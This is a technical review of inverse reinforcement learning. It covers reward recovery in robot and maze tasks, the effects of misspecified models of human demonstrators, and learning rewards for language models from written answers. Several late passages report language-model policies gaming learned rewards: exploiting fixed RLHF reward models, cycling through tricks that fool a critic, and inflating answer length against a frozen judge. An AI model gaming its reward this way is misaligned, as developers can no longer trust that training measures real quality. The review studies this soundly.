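Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO) replaces C with an adjustable coefficient μ, and replaces the largest change in reward with the square root of the summed squared changes over sampled state-action pairs. It approximates the exact policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic. After each reward update, PIRO compares the change with a target of 0.5. If the change is more than 1.5 times the target, PIRO multiplies μ by 1.5. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, PIRO divides μ by 1.5. Scores varied little when Chen and colleagues tried targets between 0.1 and 1.

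The guarantee does not apply to this version, so it can only be judged by its results. The published settings are also puzzling, because they list one reward step per round for every robot task. The penalty measures the distance from the old reward, which is zero before the first step, so the penalty has no effect on that step. If the settings are taken literally, PIRO's reward update would be the same as in Zeng and colleagues' method, and any difference in scores would have to come from something else.

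### Robots, a grid and a group of meerkats

Chen and colleagues used ten demonstrations for the pen task, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, and one for every other task. In the maze tasks, the four-legged Ant has to walk to a goal. Scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Zeng and colleagues' method | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
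| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Small maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Medium maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Pen | 1,063 | −9 | −752 | −251 | 254 |

With only one demonstration, PIRO matched or slightly beat the expert on four of the five bodies. The 2022 method had already achieved most of the improvement over GAIL on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, so that improvement came from likelihood training in general. PIRO improved on the 2022 method mainly in the mazes, where the older method failed. Even there, PIRO's learning curves fluctuated, and it reached only about a third of the expert's score in the medium maze. On the pen task it reached about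 a quarter.

Some of the rival methods may have been poorly tuned. f-IRL, which also learns an explicit reward, scored 980 on Ant here but 4,572 in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, which also used a single demonstration from the same expert. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per round, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL, although Chen and colleagues argue that it makes up for this by needing fewer rounds.

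These scores don't measure whether PIRO recovers the true reward. Chen and colleagues tested that on a 7-by-7 grid where the true reward is minus the distance to a target, and PIRO's learned reward closely resembled it. They also learned a reward for Lunar Lander, added wind, and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy usually landed but sometimes failed, and they give no scores. These results are encouraging but limited evidence of reward recovery, and none of them come from the larger tasks.

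The last experiment used twenty 12-minute videos of a group of zoo meerkats, which a team including three of the PIRO researchers had earlier filmed and labelled with each animal's behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave PIRO sequences of 30 steps, with 25 possible actions, such as particular behaviours and moves between zones of the enclosure. The state recorded the animal's zone and how many others were nearby. PIRO's simulated meerkats matched how the real ones divided their time among the zones more closely than any other method's did, though AIRL and IQ-Learn also had low errors. Because a meerkat's true reward is unknown, the experiment could test only imitation.

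### Steady progress towards a wrong reward

Training can raise the likelihood at every step and still produce a reward that misrepresents the expert's preferences. Suppose two towns are joined by a one-mile road full of potholes and a two-mile road that is smooth, and drivers take the smooth one 70% of the time. If mileage is the only feature, the likelihood is highest at a reward of +0.85 per mile. The model then matches the drivers' choices exactly, but it does so by treating extra distance as desirable. If both roads were smooth, it would still predict that 70% of drivers take the longer one.

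Training would not reveal the mistake, because it doesn't oscillate and the fit is perfect. More trips between the same towns would only make the learner more certain of the 0.85. Shaping causes the same problem even when no feature is missing.

### How quickly more demonstrations help

More demonstrations do reduce the other kind of error, which comes from seeing too small a sample of the expert's behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how fast this happens when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It measures the squared error in the weights, giving more importance to weights that affect behaviour more. It also measures the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the model's, beyond what the best weights would leave. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Earlier results guaranteed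 only 1/√n for prediction error. With a hundred times as much data, the earlier bound falls tenfold and the new one a hundredfold.

The faster rate comes from the likelihood being nearly flat around its peak, so the loss from a small error in the cost grows with the square of that error. In the taxi section's example, drivers choose a 1-mile route over a 2-mile route nine times in ten, which corresponds to a cost of 2.2 per mile. An estimate of that cost is typically off by about 0.33 with 100 trips and about 0.033 with 10,000, so the loss falls from about 0.005 to 0.00005.

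If the model is correct and each action has only one possible result, the loss for large n is about d/(2n), where d is the number of features. For the Pittsburgh taxi model, with 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, that is about 0.006 per trip. More trips would have barely improved that model, and most of its wrong predictions must have come from what its features and assumptions left out. In the same setting, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can estimate the weights at a rate faster than 1/n.

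The upper bounds hold even if no reward in the chosen family explains the expert's behaviour, but the learner then converges on the best reward in that family, which may be badly wrong. The bounds assume that any change in the weights would change behaviour. If that assumption fails, the demonstrations can determine only the part of the reward that affects behaviour. The paper contains no experiments, and its rates don't cover neural-network rewards like PIRO's.

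It also shows that, with unlimited data, maximising the likelihood gives the same reward as solving Ho and Ermon's two-player problem. With limited data, the two are guaranteed to give the same reward only if actions have predictable results. Otherwise, the objectives differ by a term that measures luck, or how much better or worse the expert's recorded outcomes were than the average outcome of the same actions. This term can give the likelihood several peaks, so a search can get stuck on a lower one. The two-player problem has no such false solutions when rewards are linear. The two-player objective is therefore easier to solve in this respect, and the instability of adversarial training comes from how the algorithms search and the networks they use.

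Behavioural cloning has a similar 1/n guarantee if the policy's log-probabilities are built from d features. In predictable environments, IRL therefore needs fewer demonstrations only when the expert's reward is simpler to describe than the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that IRL and cloning become the same problem if the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of every policy cloning could learn.

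## Human demonstrators: when the model of the expert is wrong

More demonstrations reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a wrong model of how the demonstrator makes choices. In most of the experiments so far, the demonstrator was a program whose workings the researchers knew. With human demonstrators, the learner has to rely on a guess about how they choose. In an essay on using IRL to learn human values, Steinhardt and Evans list three things the learner can get wrong about a person: what they are able to do, what they know, and what they are planning.

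A learner that is wrong about what a person was able to do can mistake inability for preference. If it thinks a commuter could have taken a train when none was running, it may conclude that the commuter dislikes trains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about the available options can be catastrophic in some cases. Mistakes about what the person knew have similar effects. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink.

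A learner's mistakes about a person's plans are hard to detect because the wrong explanation can predict behaviour well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that models the goal correctly could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring it below 99%. Training on prediction alone would then favour the false explanation.

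### Alice puts off her paper

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing it brings a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A fully rational person would write it on day 1 or not at all, because waiting gains nothing. If Alice waits, a learner that assumes she is rational infers that R is less than 1.

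But people often discount hyperbolically, so a short delay matters much more when it starts now than when it starts in a month. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Her true R is 5, and she receives it the day after the deadline. Each morning, working today feels like an effort of 1 and working tomorrow like an effort of 0.5, so she waits. On day 9 she can't wait any longer. The reward is one day away and feels like 2.5, which is more than the effort of 1, so she writes the paper.

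In the simulation, a learner that allowed for random mistakes but not for hyperbolic discounting was very confident after six days that Alice didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on the last day, the learner's estimate of R only returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed all her behaviour to chance. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she didn't care.

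### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The second learner did better because the researchers knew which bias to add. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could work out both the biases and the reward from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

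policy = p(R).

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The learner sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one. The expert in the three-cell corridor, who always presses right, could be any of these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational | +1 in cell 3 |
| Anti-rational: acts as a rational agent would if every reward changed sign | −1 in cell 3 |
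| Indifferent: presses right whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy: considers only the immediate reward | +1 for pressing right |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. They also show that a learner that picks one of the compatible rewards and maximises it could still incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

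Observing the expert in more environments doesn't solve this problem. If the learner correctly assumes that the expert plans rationally, watching the expert in a longer corridor can distinguish the cell reward from the button reward. But the first two rows of the table predict the same behavior in every corridor, so more observations can't distinguish them. A machine trying to help the expert would bring the expert to cell 3 if it relied on the first row, and keep the expert away from that cell if it relied on the second.

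### Whether simplicity selects the right pair

When several explanations fit the data, a common response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They argue in three steps that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Adding a few commands to that program gives the third or fourth row of the table. In one, the planner returns the behaviour whatever the reward, and in the other, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does. These two pairs are therefore about as short as any compatible pair can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more commands,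 so the second row is about as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair of planner and reward function is considerably longer than the shortest pairs, because it has to specify exactly which actions were mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time. They conclude that the true pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

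The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the extra commands are short. Inventing a language in which the true pair has a one-character name would only build the answer into the language. A more serious gap is that "about as short" allows for a constant that nobody has calculated. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 20-bit difference makes one pair about a million times as likely as another. Simplicity might therefore strongly favour one row of the table. For the first two rows, though, the choice would depend on little more than convention, because a planner that minimises costs is no harder to program than one that maximises rewards. Ho and Ermon, for example, wrote their method in costs.

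The conjecture is less certain than the proofs, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well specify their goals and then simulate their flawed planning. The true pair of goals and planning would then be about as short as the other pairs, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't rule it out, though it still wouldn't select it.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann considered penalising slow programs, but found that the wrong pairs can be fast as well as short. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because the third row has the simplest possible reward and the fourth has a very simple planner.

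Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision might help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both motives are consistent with a single call, but observing the calculation behind it could help tell them apart. Someone would still have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent her opponent.

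### Adding assumptions about people

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to infer what people want.

If we assume that people usually get what they want more often than chance, we can easily exclude the pairs in the table with anti-rational or indifferent planners. This assumption doesn't exclude the greedy planner, which gets exactly what the button reward rewards. Excluding that planner requires an assumption about rewards, such as AIRL's restriction to rewards that depend only on the state.

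Researchers have also built specific biases into their models of the demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* lists work on hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk, and a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues of many biases from psychology. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

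Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising early method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational one. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested learned biases, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. It also still requires assumptions that don't come from the demonstrations. Starting from near-rationality, for example, requires the sensible assumption that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational.

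### Which errors are harmless

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless for the standard models. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward under which its model of the demonstrator reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. An error in that model is harmless by their stricter standard if the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and by their weaker standard if the two rewards have the same best policies.

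| Assumed expert | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann formula with optimal values | Wrong β | Any error, if the real expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Boltzmann formula with soft values | Wrong β | No simple description |

The Boltzmann formula with optimal values can therefore be wrong about how often people make each kind of mistake and still lead to the right policy, as long as their most common action in each state is the best one. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she usually waits when she should write.

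None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate proved the same for almost any natural model of an expert. The result for γ surprised them, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell from a person's behaviour which γ they used.

A small example shows the difference between these errors. A person can take a small prize now, wait ten days for a large one, or take nothing. The prizes are worth 2 and 8 to them, γ is 0.9 per day and β is 1. After discounting, the large prize is worth 8 × 0.9¹⁰, or 2.79, so the person chooses it 66% of the time, the small prize 30% and nothing 4%. The learner knows that taking nothing is worth zero and infers the other two values from these percentages. The last two columns show what happens when a machine uses the learned reward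 with the correct γ and the correct wait.

| Learner's mistake | Small prize | Large prize | Large prize after discounting | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 2.79 | Large |
| Assumes β = 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.39 | Large |
| Assumes γ = 0.99 | 2 | 3.08 | 1.08 | Small |
| Assumes a five-day wait | 2 | 4.72 | 1.65 | Small |

The wrong β halves every value, so the ranking of the prizes stays the same. The other two mistakes lower only the value of the large prize. A machine that also planned with γ = 0.99 would choose correctly here, because the two errors would cancel. But if the wait grew to 20 days, the person would prefer the small prize, since the large one would be worth only 0.97 to them. The machine would calculate its value as 2.52 and still choose to wait.

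These theorems apply when the best policies or the ranking must be exactly right. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor γ to give a nearly correct ranking, but they did not analyse that case. They also noted exceptions. For example, if the learner knows that only one transition earns any reward, γ does not affect which policy is best.

Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how wrong the learned reward is. They remove shaping and other differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, then rescale the learned and true rewards to the same size and compare them. The resulting measure is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model of the expert can lead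 to very large errors in the learned reward.

### A more hopeful study

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether more accurate models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards. They measured error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

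A model that predicts a person's choices almost perfectly can still lead a learner to the wrong reward. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. This person's θ is close to 0, so they prefer low numbers, but they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval next to 1. If that interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But a learner that sees a single choice from that interval will infer that θ is close to 1, which is almost as wrong as possible.

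Hong and colleagues proved that such a quirk can exist for any dataset in any task with continuous actions. They consider it unlikely in practice, because it would have to coincide with the actions that happen to be in the data.

Their main theorem is more encouraging:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence in the states the person visits.

The result assumes that a single θ fits the data best and that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c. The second condition roughly means that once raising θ has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid where this fails, because going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

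They also derived limits on the divergence caused by wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor. For discounting, with |A| actions and rewards no larger than R, the limit is

2|A|R × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

This bound is too loose to be reassuring. One of their test environments had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98. If the person's discount factor were 0.97 instead, the bound would allow a divergence of 500, while the squared error in θ could never exceed 9 in that environment. Unless c is very large, the bound rules nothing out, so the experiments matter more.

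In three small gridworlds, the learner inferred the reward for reaching a distant goal from simulated people's behavior. A nearer stopping point was worth 1, lava could trap the agent, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often moves went wrong, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the person. The same happened in Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred where the landing pad was from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished training.

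Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people and trained a behavioural clone on the combined data. The people tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gave the learner a series of models of the demonstrator that mixed a near-optimal pilot with this clone. The learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the clone's share increased.

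This is good evidence that reward inference doesn't always fail badly when the model is slightly wrong. But the models in this series improved by moving directly towards the right answer, and researchers studying real people don't know which direction that is. The learner also had only one number to infer in each experiment. Unlike a reward, a landing pad's position can't be confused with its opposite or hidden by shaping.

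### How both can be right

The two groups measure error differently, and the same error can be small by one measure and large by the other. Suppose a person chooses the first of two options 50.1% of the time. With β = 1, the first option is worth 0.004 more to them than the second. If the learner's model is off by 0.2 percentage points, the learner may infer that the second is worth 0.004 more. The error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the inferred difference is off by 0.008. It is 1, the largest possible value, by the measure in Skalse and Abate's follow-up, because the learned reward ranks the options in reverse.

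If the person really is almost indifferent, the mistake hardly matters to them, and the first measure gives the more sensible answer. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly would produce the same percentages, and for that person the reversal could be serious. The learner can't distinguish these two cases from behaviour alone.

The two groups also make different assumptions about what the learner already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, while Skalse and Abate allow for every reward function unless the learner has a reason to exclude some. The follow-up criticises Hong and colleagues for assuming a single best fit and for leaving the curvature condition largely unexamined, both of which Hong and colleagues acknowledge as limitations. The hopeful result therefore applies best to narrow value learning, where researchers know the form of the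 reward and need only estimate a few numbers, while the pessimistic one is more relevant to ambitious value learning.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the risk of a wrong formula for people's mistakes by not using one. It requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

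Kim and colleagues proved that the remaining rewards can be close to correct even if no demonstrator performs well, as long as the demonstrators' skills together cover enough of the task. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned reward, so lower is better.

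| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Kim and colleagues' | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Kim and colleagues' | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second version, maximum entropy IRL learned almost nothing from the extra demonstrators. It tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them ignored any given portal.

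The team also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five different tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model scored the correct answer above a near miss 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64% with one. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The limits on people's shortcomings are normative assumptions too. They exclude an anti-rational planner by assuming that nobody plans that badly. If a limit is too strict, the learner may discard the true reward, and if it is too loose, too many rewards remain. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. It picks the one that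 best separates the demonstrators from a policy that someone has identified as worse. The experiments used programs as demonstrators, so they don't show how easy it would be to set suitable limits for real people.

### Experts who see more than the learner

Sometimes the demonstrator makes no mistake, but the record is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and that the doctors are wrong 25% of the time. A machine designed to improve on the doctors would then give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

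Econometricians already attribute seemingly random choices to information missing from the data because, as Rawat and Rust explain, a Markov decision process generally has a best policy with no randomness. Benac and colleagues use this assumption to measure how much is missing. Their method first learns one reward for all the recorded cases, then looks for the smallest adjustment to that reward in each case that makes the expert's actions look optimal. Larger adjustments suggest that more information is missing.

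They checked this on simulated navigation tasks where they knew what was missing. When one hidden fact determined the expert's choices, the average adjustment was 1.2 in a task with one decision and 1.1 in a task with two. When two separate facts determined the two decisions, it rose to 2.7.

They also used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The learner had to explain when clinicians gave fluids, drugs to raise blood pressure, both, or neither.

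| Information given to the learner | Actions matched by standard IRL | Matched with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The higher match rates are not strong evidence for the method, because each hospital stay gets its own adjustment, fitted to the actions in that stay. The average adjustment, in the last column, is more informative. Adding measurements that carry little information about treatment barely changed it, while adding all the recorded measurements cut it by more than half.

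The adjustment that remains after all the measurements are included could reflect things the clinicians saw at the bedside that nobody recorded, or it could reflect bad decisions. The method can't distinguish the two because it assumes the clinicians were nearly optimal. Benac and colleagues recommend using the result to decide whether a dataset needs better measurements or more cautious analysis. That seems safer than training a machine to treat patients according to the inferred reward.

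## Language models: learning a reward from written answers

A written answer is a more complete record than a hospital chart, because the learner sees the question and every word of the reply, and lacks only the writer's thinking. Language models fit the imitation setting directly because they write by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of one. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a demonstration is an answer that a person or a stronger model wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning on such answers is behavioural cloning and has its usual weakness, that the model learns to continue the expert's text but then has to continue its own.

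The dynamics are trivial because choosing a token just adds it to the text. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) therefore treats the whole answer as one action in a one-step problem, though judging that answer remains difficult.

Trivial dynamics also remove some of the ambiguity about rewards. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 and no discounting, the formula from the section on changed mazes gives each token a reward of ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). Over a whole answer, the V terms cancel except for the first, so

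total reward of an answer = ln(probability that the expert writes it) + V(prompt).

If the expert writes answer A three times as often as answer B, A's total reward is ln 3 (about 1.10) higher than B's, whatever V is. We still can't tell from the demonstrations how that total divides among the tokens. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary fine-tuning implicitly learns a token-level reward, and they improved fine-tuned models by training them further on that reward.

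### From small text models to answer checkers

By 2018, researchers had applied adversarial imitation to text, using small recurrent networks. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods that followed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became popular. It learns a reward from people's comparisons of answers, much as T-REX learns from ranked games. But policies learned to exploit these fixed reward models, and developers of reasoning models turned to programs that check whether an answer is correct. These programs work for arithmetic and code but not for poems or literature reviews.

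Interest in learning from demonstrations has revived because good examples of poems and reviews are easy to find. In *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, Zeng (2025) adapted maximum-likelihood IRL to language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model against a discriminator that had learned to recognise GPT-5-Chat's answers. The smaller model became comparable to GPT-5-Chat on one automatic evaluation.

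### A critic that compares two answers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) wanted to teach a model to reason using only experts' final answers. Cloning is awkward here because the model should reason before it answers, and the demonstrations contain no reasoning. Calculating how likely the model is to reach the expert's answer would mean summing over every line of reasoning that might lead to it.

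Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it is given the question and two unlabelled answers, one from the policy and one from the expert. After reasoning about them, it either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer. On the two mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6. The critic therefore does best to pick an answer only when that pick is more than 55% likely to be right, and a policy that gives the same answer as the expert can expect a tie and a reward of 0.6.

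Cai and colleagues used three datasets:

- Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations.
- DeepMath contains about 103,000 varied mathematics problems with their final answers.
- The poetry set contains about 40,000 human poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to go with each one.

The policies were small Qwen2.5 models that had no special training in reasoning. In the table, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own. "Own probability" rewards reasoning that raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer. The poetry column shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem to the human one.

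| Method | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath (7 billion) | Poetry (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Own probability | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat every other method that had no checker, and on Countdown it nearly matched training with a checker. The DeepMath result is weaker evidence about tasks without a checker than it seems, because correct final answers are also what a checker needs. Poetry is the real test of the idea, but that result depends on GPT-5's judgments of the poems.

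The critic was still useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. GAIL's discriminator would be no help once the policy imitated the expert perfectly, but this policy was still far from perfect.

Training depended on several safeguards. Without a store of old answers to train the critic on, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic could no longer detect it. Eventually the critic labelled everything a tie. DeepMath accuracy for the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about what fine-tuning achieved. A critic that could not reason before deciding also ended up giving only ties. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with every safeguard in place, although the poems improved overall.

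### Larger judges give better rewards

Bou and colleagues use a separate model as the judge. It receives one answer at a time, without the policy's reasoning, and estimates the probability D that the answer came from the reference set, which serves as the reward. They pause the judge's training whenever it becomes too accurate.

They tested the method on three tasks with known answers and used a checker only to measure the results. "Countdown-Code" is a programming version of Countdown, and the chemistry task is to work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

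| Method | Four-digit multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Smaller judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Answer checker | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |

The policies with larger judges trained for longer than those with the checker, so their small leads on the first two tasks mean little. It is still impressive that a judge can replace a checker at all. A wrong product looks like a right one, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of multiplication, which is presumably why larger judges do better. In chemistry, the judge may also help by scoring some wrong answers above others, whereas a checker gives no guidance when every attempt fails. But plain fine-tuning beat both by a wide margin in chemistry, so a learned reward is not always worth the effort.

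### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A single score for a long answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar tried to learn a finer reward from demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning (*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that each token came from the expert, then uses AIRL's reward formula, ln D − ln(1 − D). The sparse version gives a reward only at the last token, the interval version at every fifteenth token, and the dense version at every token.

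R-AIRL labels the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's, and bad if it doesn't, because simply training the classifier to separate the expert's text from the policy's would teach it to recognise style. It also creates bad examples by changing numbers or swapping signs in copies of the expert's reasoning.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters got these results:

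| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 70.1% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% |
| Answer checker | 89.0% |

Across three models and three datasets, the sparse version beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. The dense version was the least stable. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. The learned reward also rose during training while accuracy did not, so a rising reward is not a reliable sign of progress.

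Much of the method's success depends on matching the expert's final answer, which amounts to a correctness check on arithmetic, where each problem has one right answer. When Fanconi and colleagues removed the matching, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 56% to 31%, and the correlation between reward and correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18. The method needs no separate checker, but its success on arithmetic is weak evidence that it would work on essays, where two good answers rarely match.

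The token scores did help locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues took a set of correct solutions, planted one mistake in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the dense version for a Llama model, the drop came within one token of the mistake 66% of the time, about 54 percentage points above chance. However, the planted mistakes were the same kinds as the corruptions used in training, so natural errors may be harder to find.

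### What happens when the judge stops learning

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) built a judge simple enough to inspect. It uses only eight features of an answer, including helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, the mix of topics, and the length. The demonstrations were GPT-5.1's answers to 4,000 prompts, written for either adults or children.

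They first trained the judge once and froze it. It had learned to reward longer answers more, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the judge scored a random policy answer as more expert-like than a random demonstration about 92% of the time. When they instead kept retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

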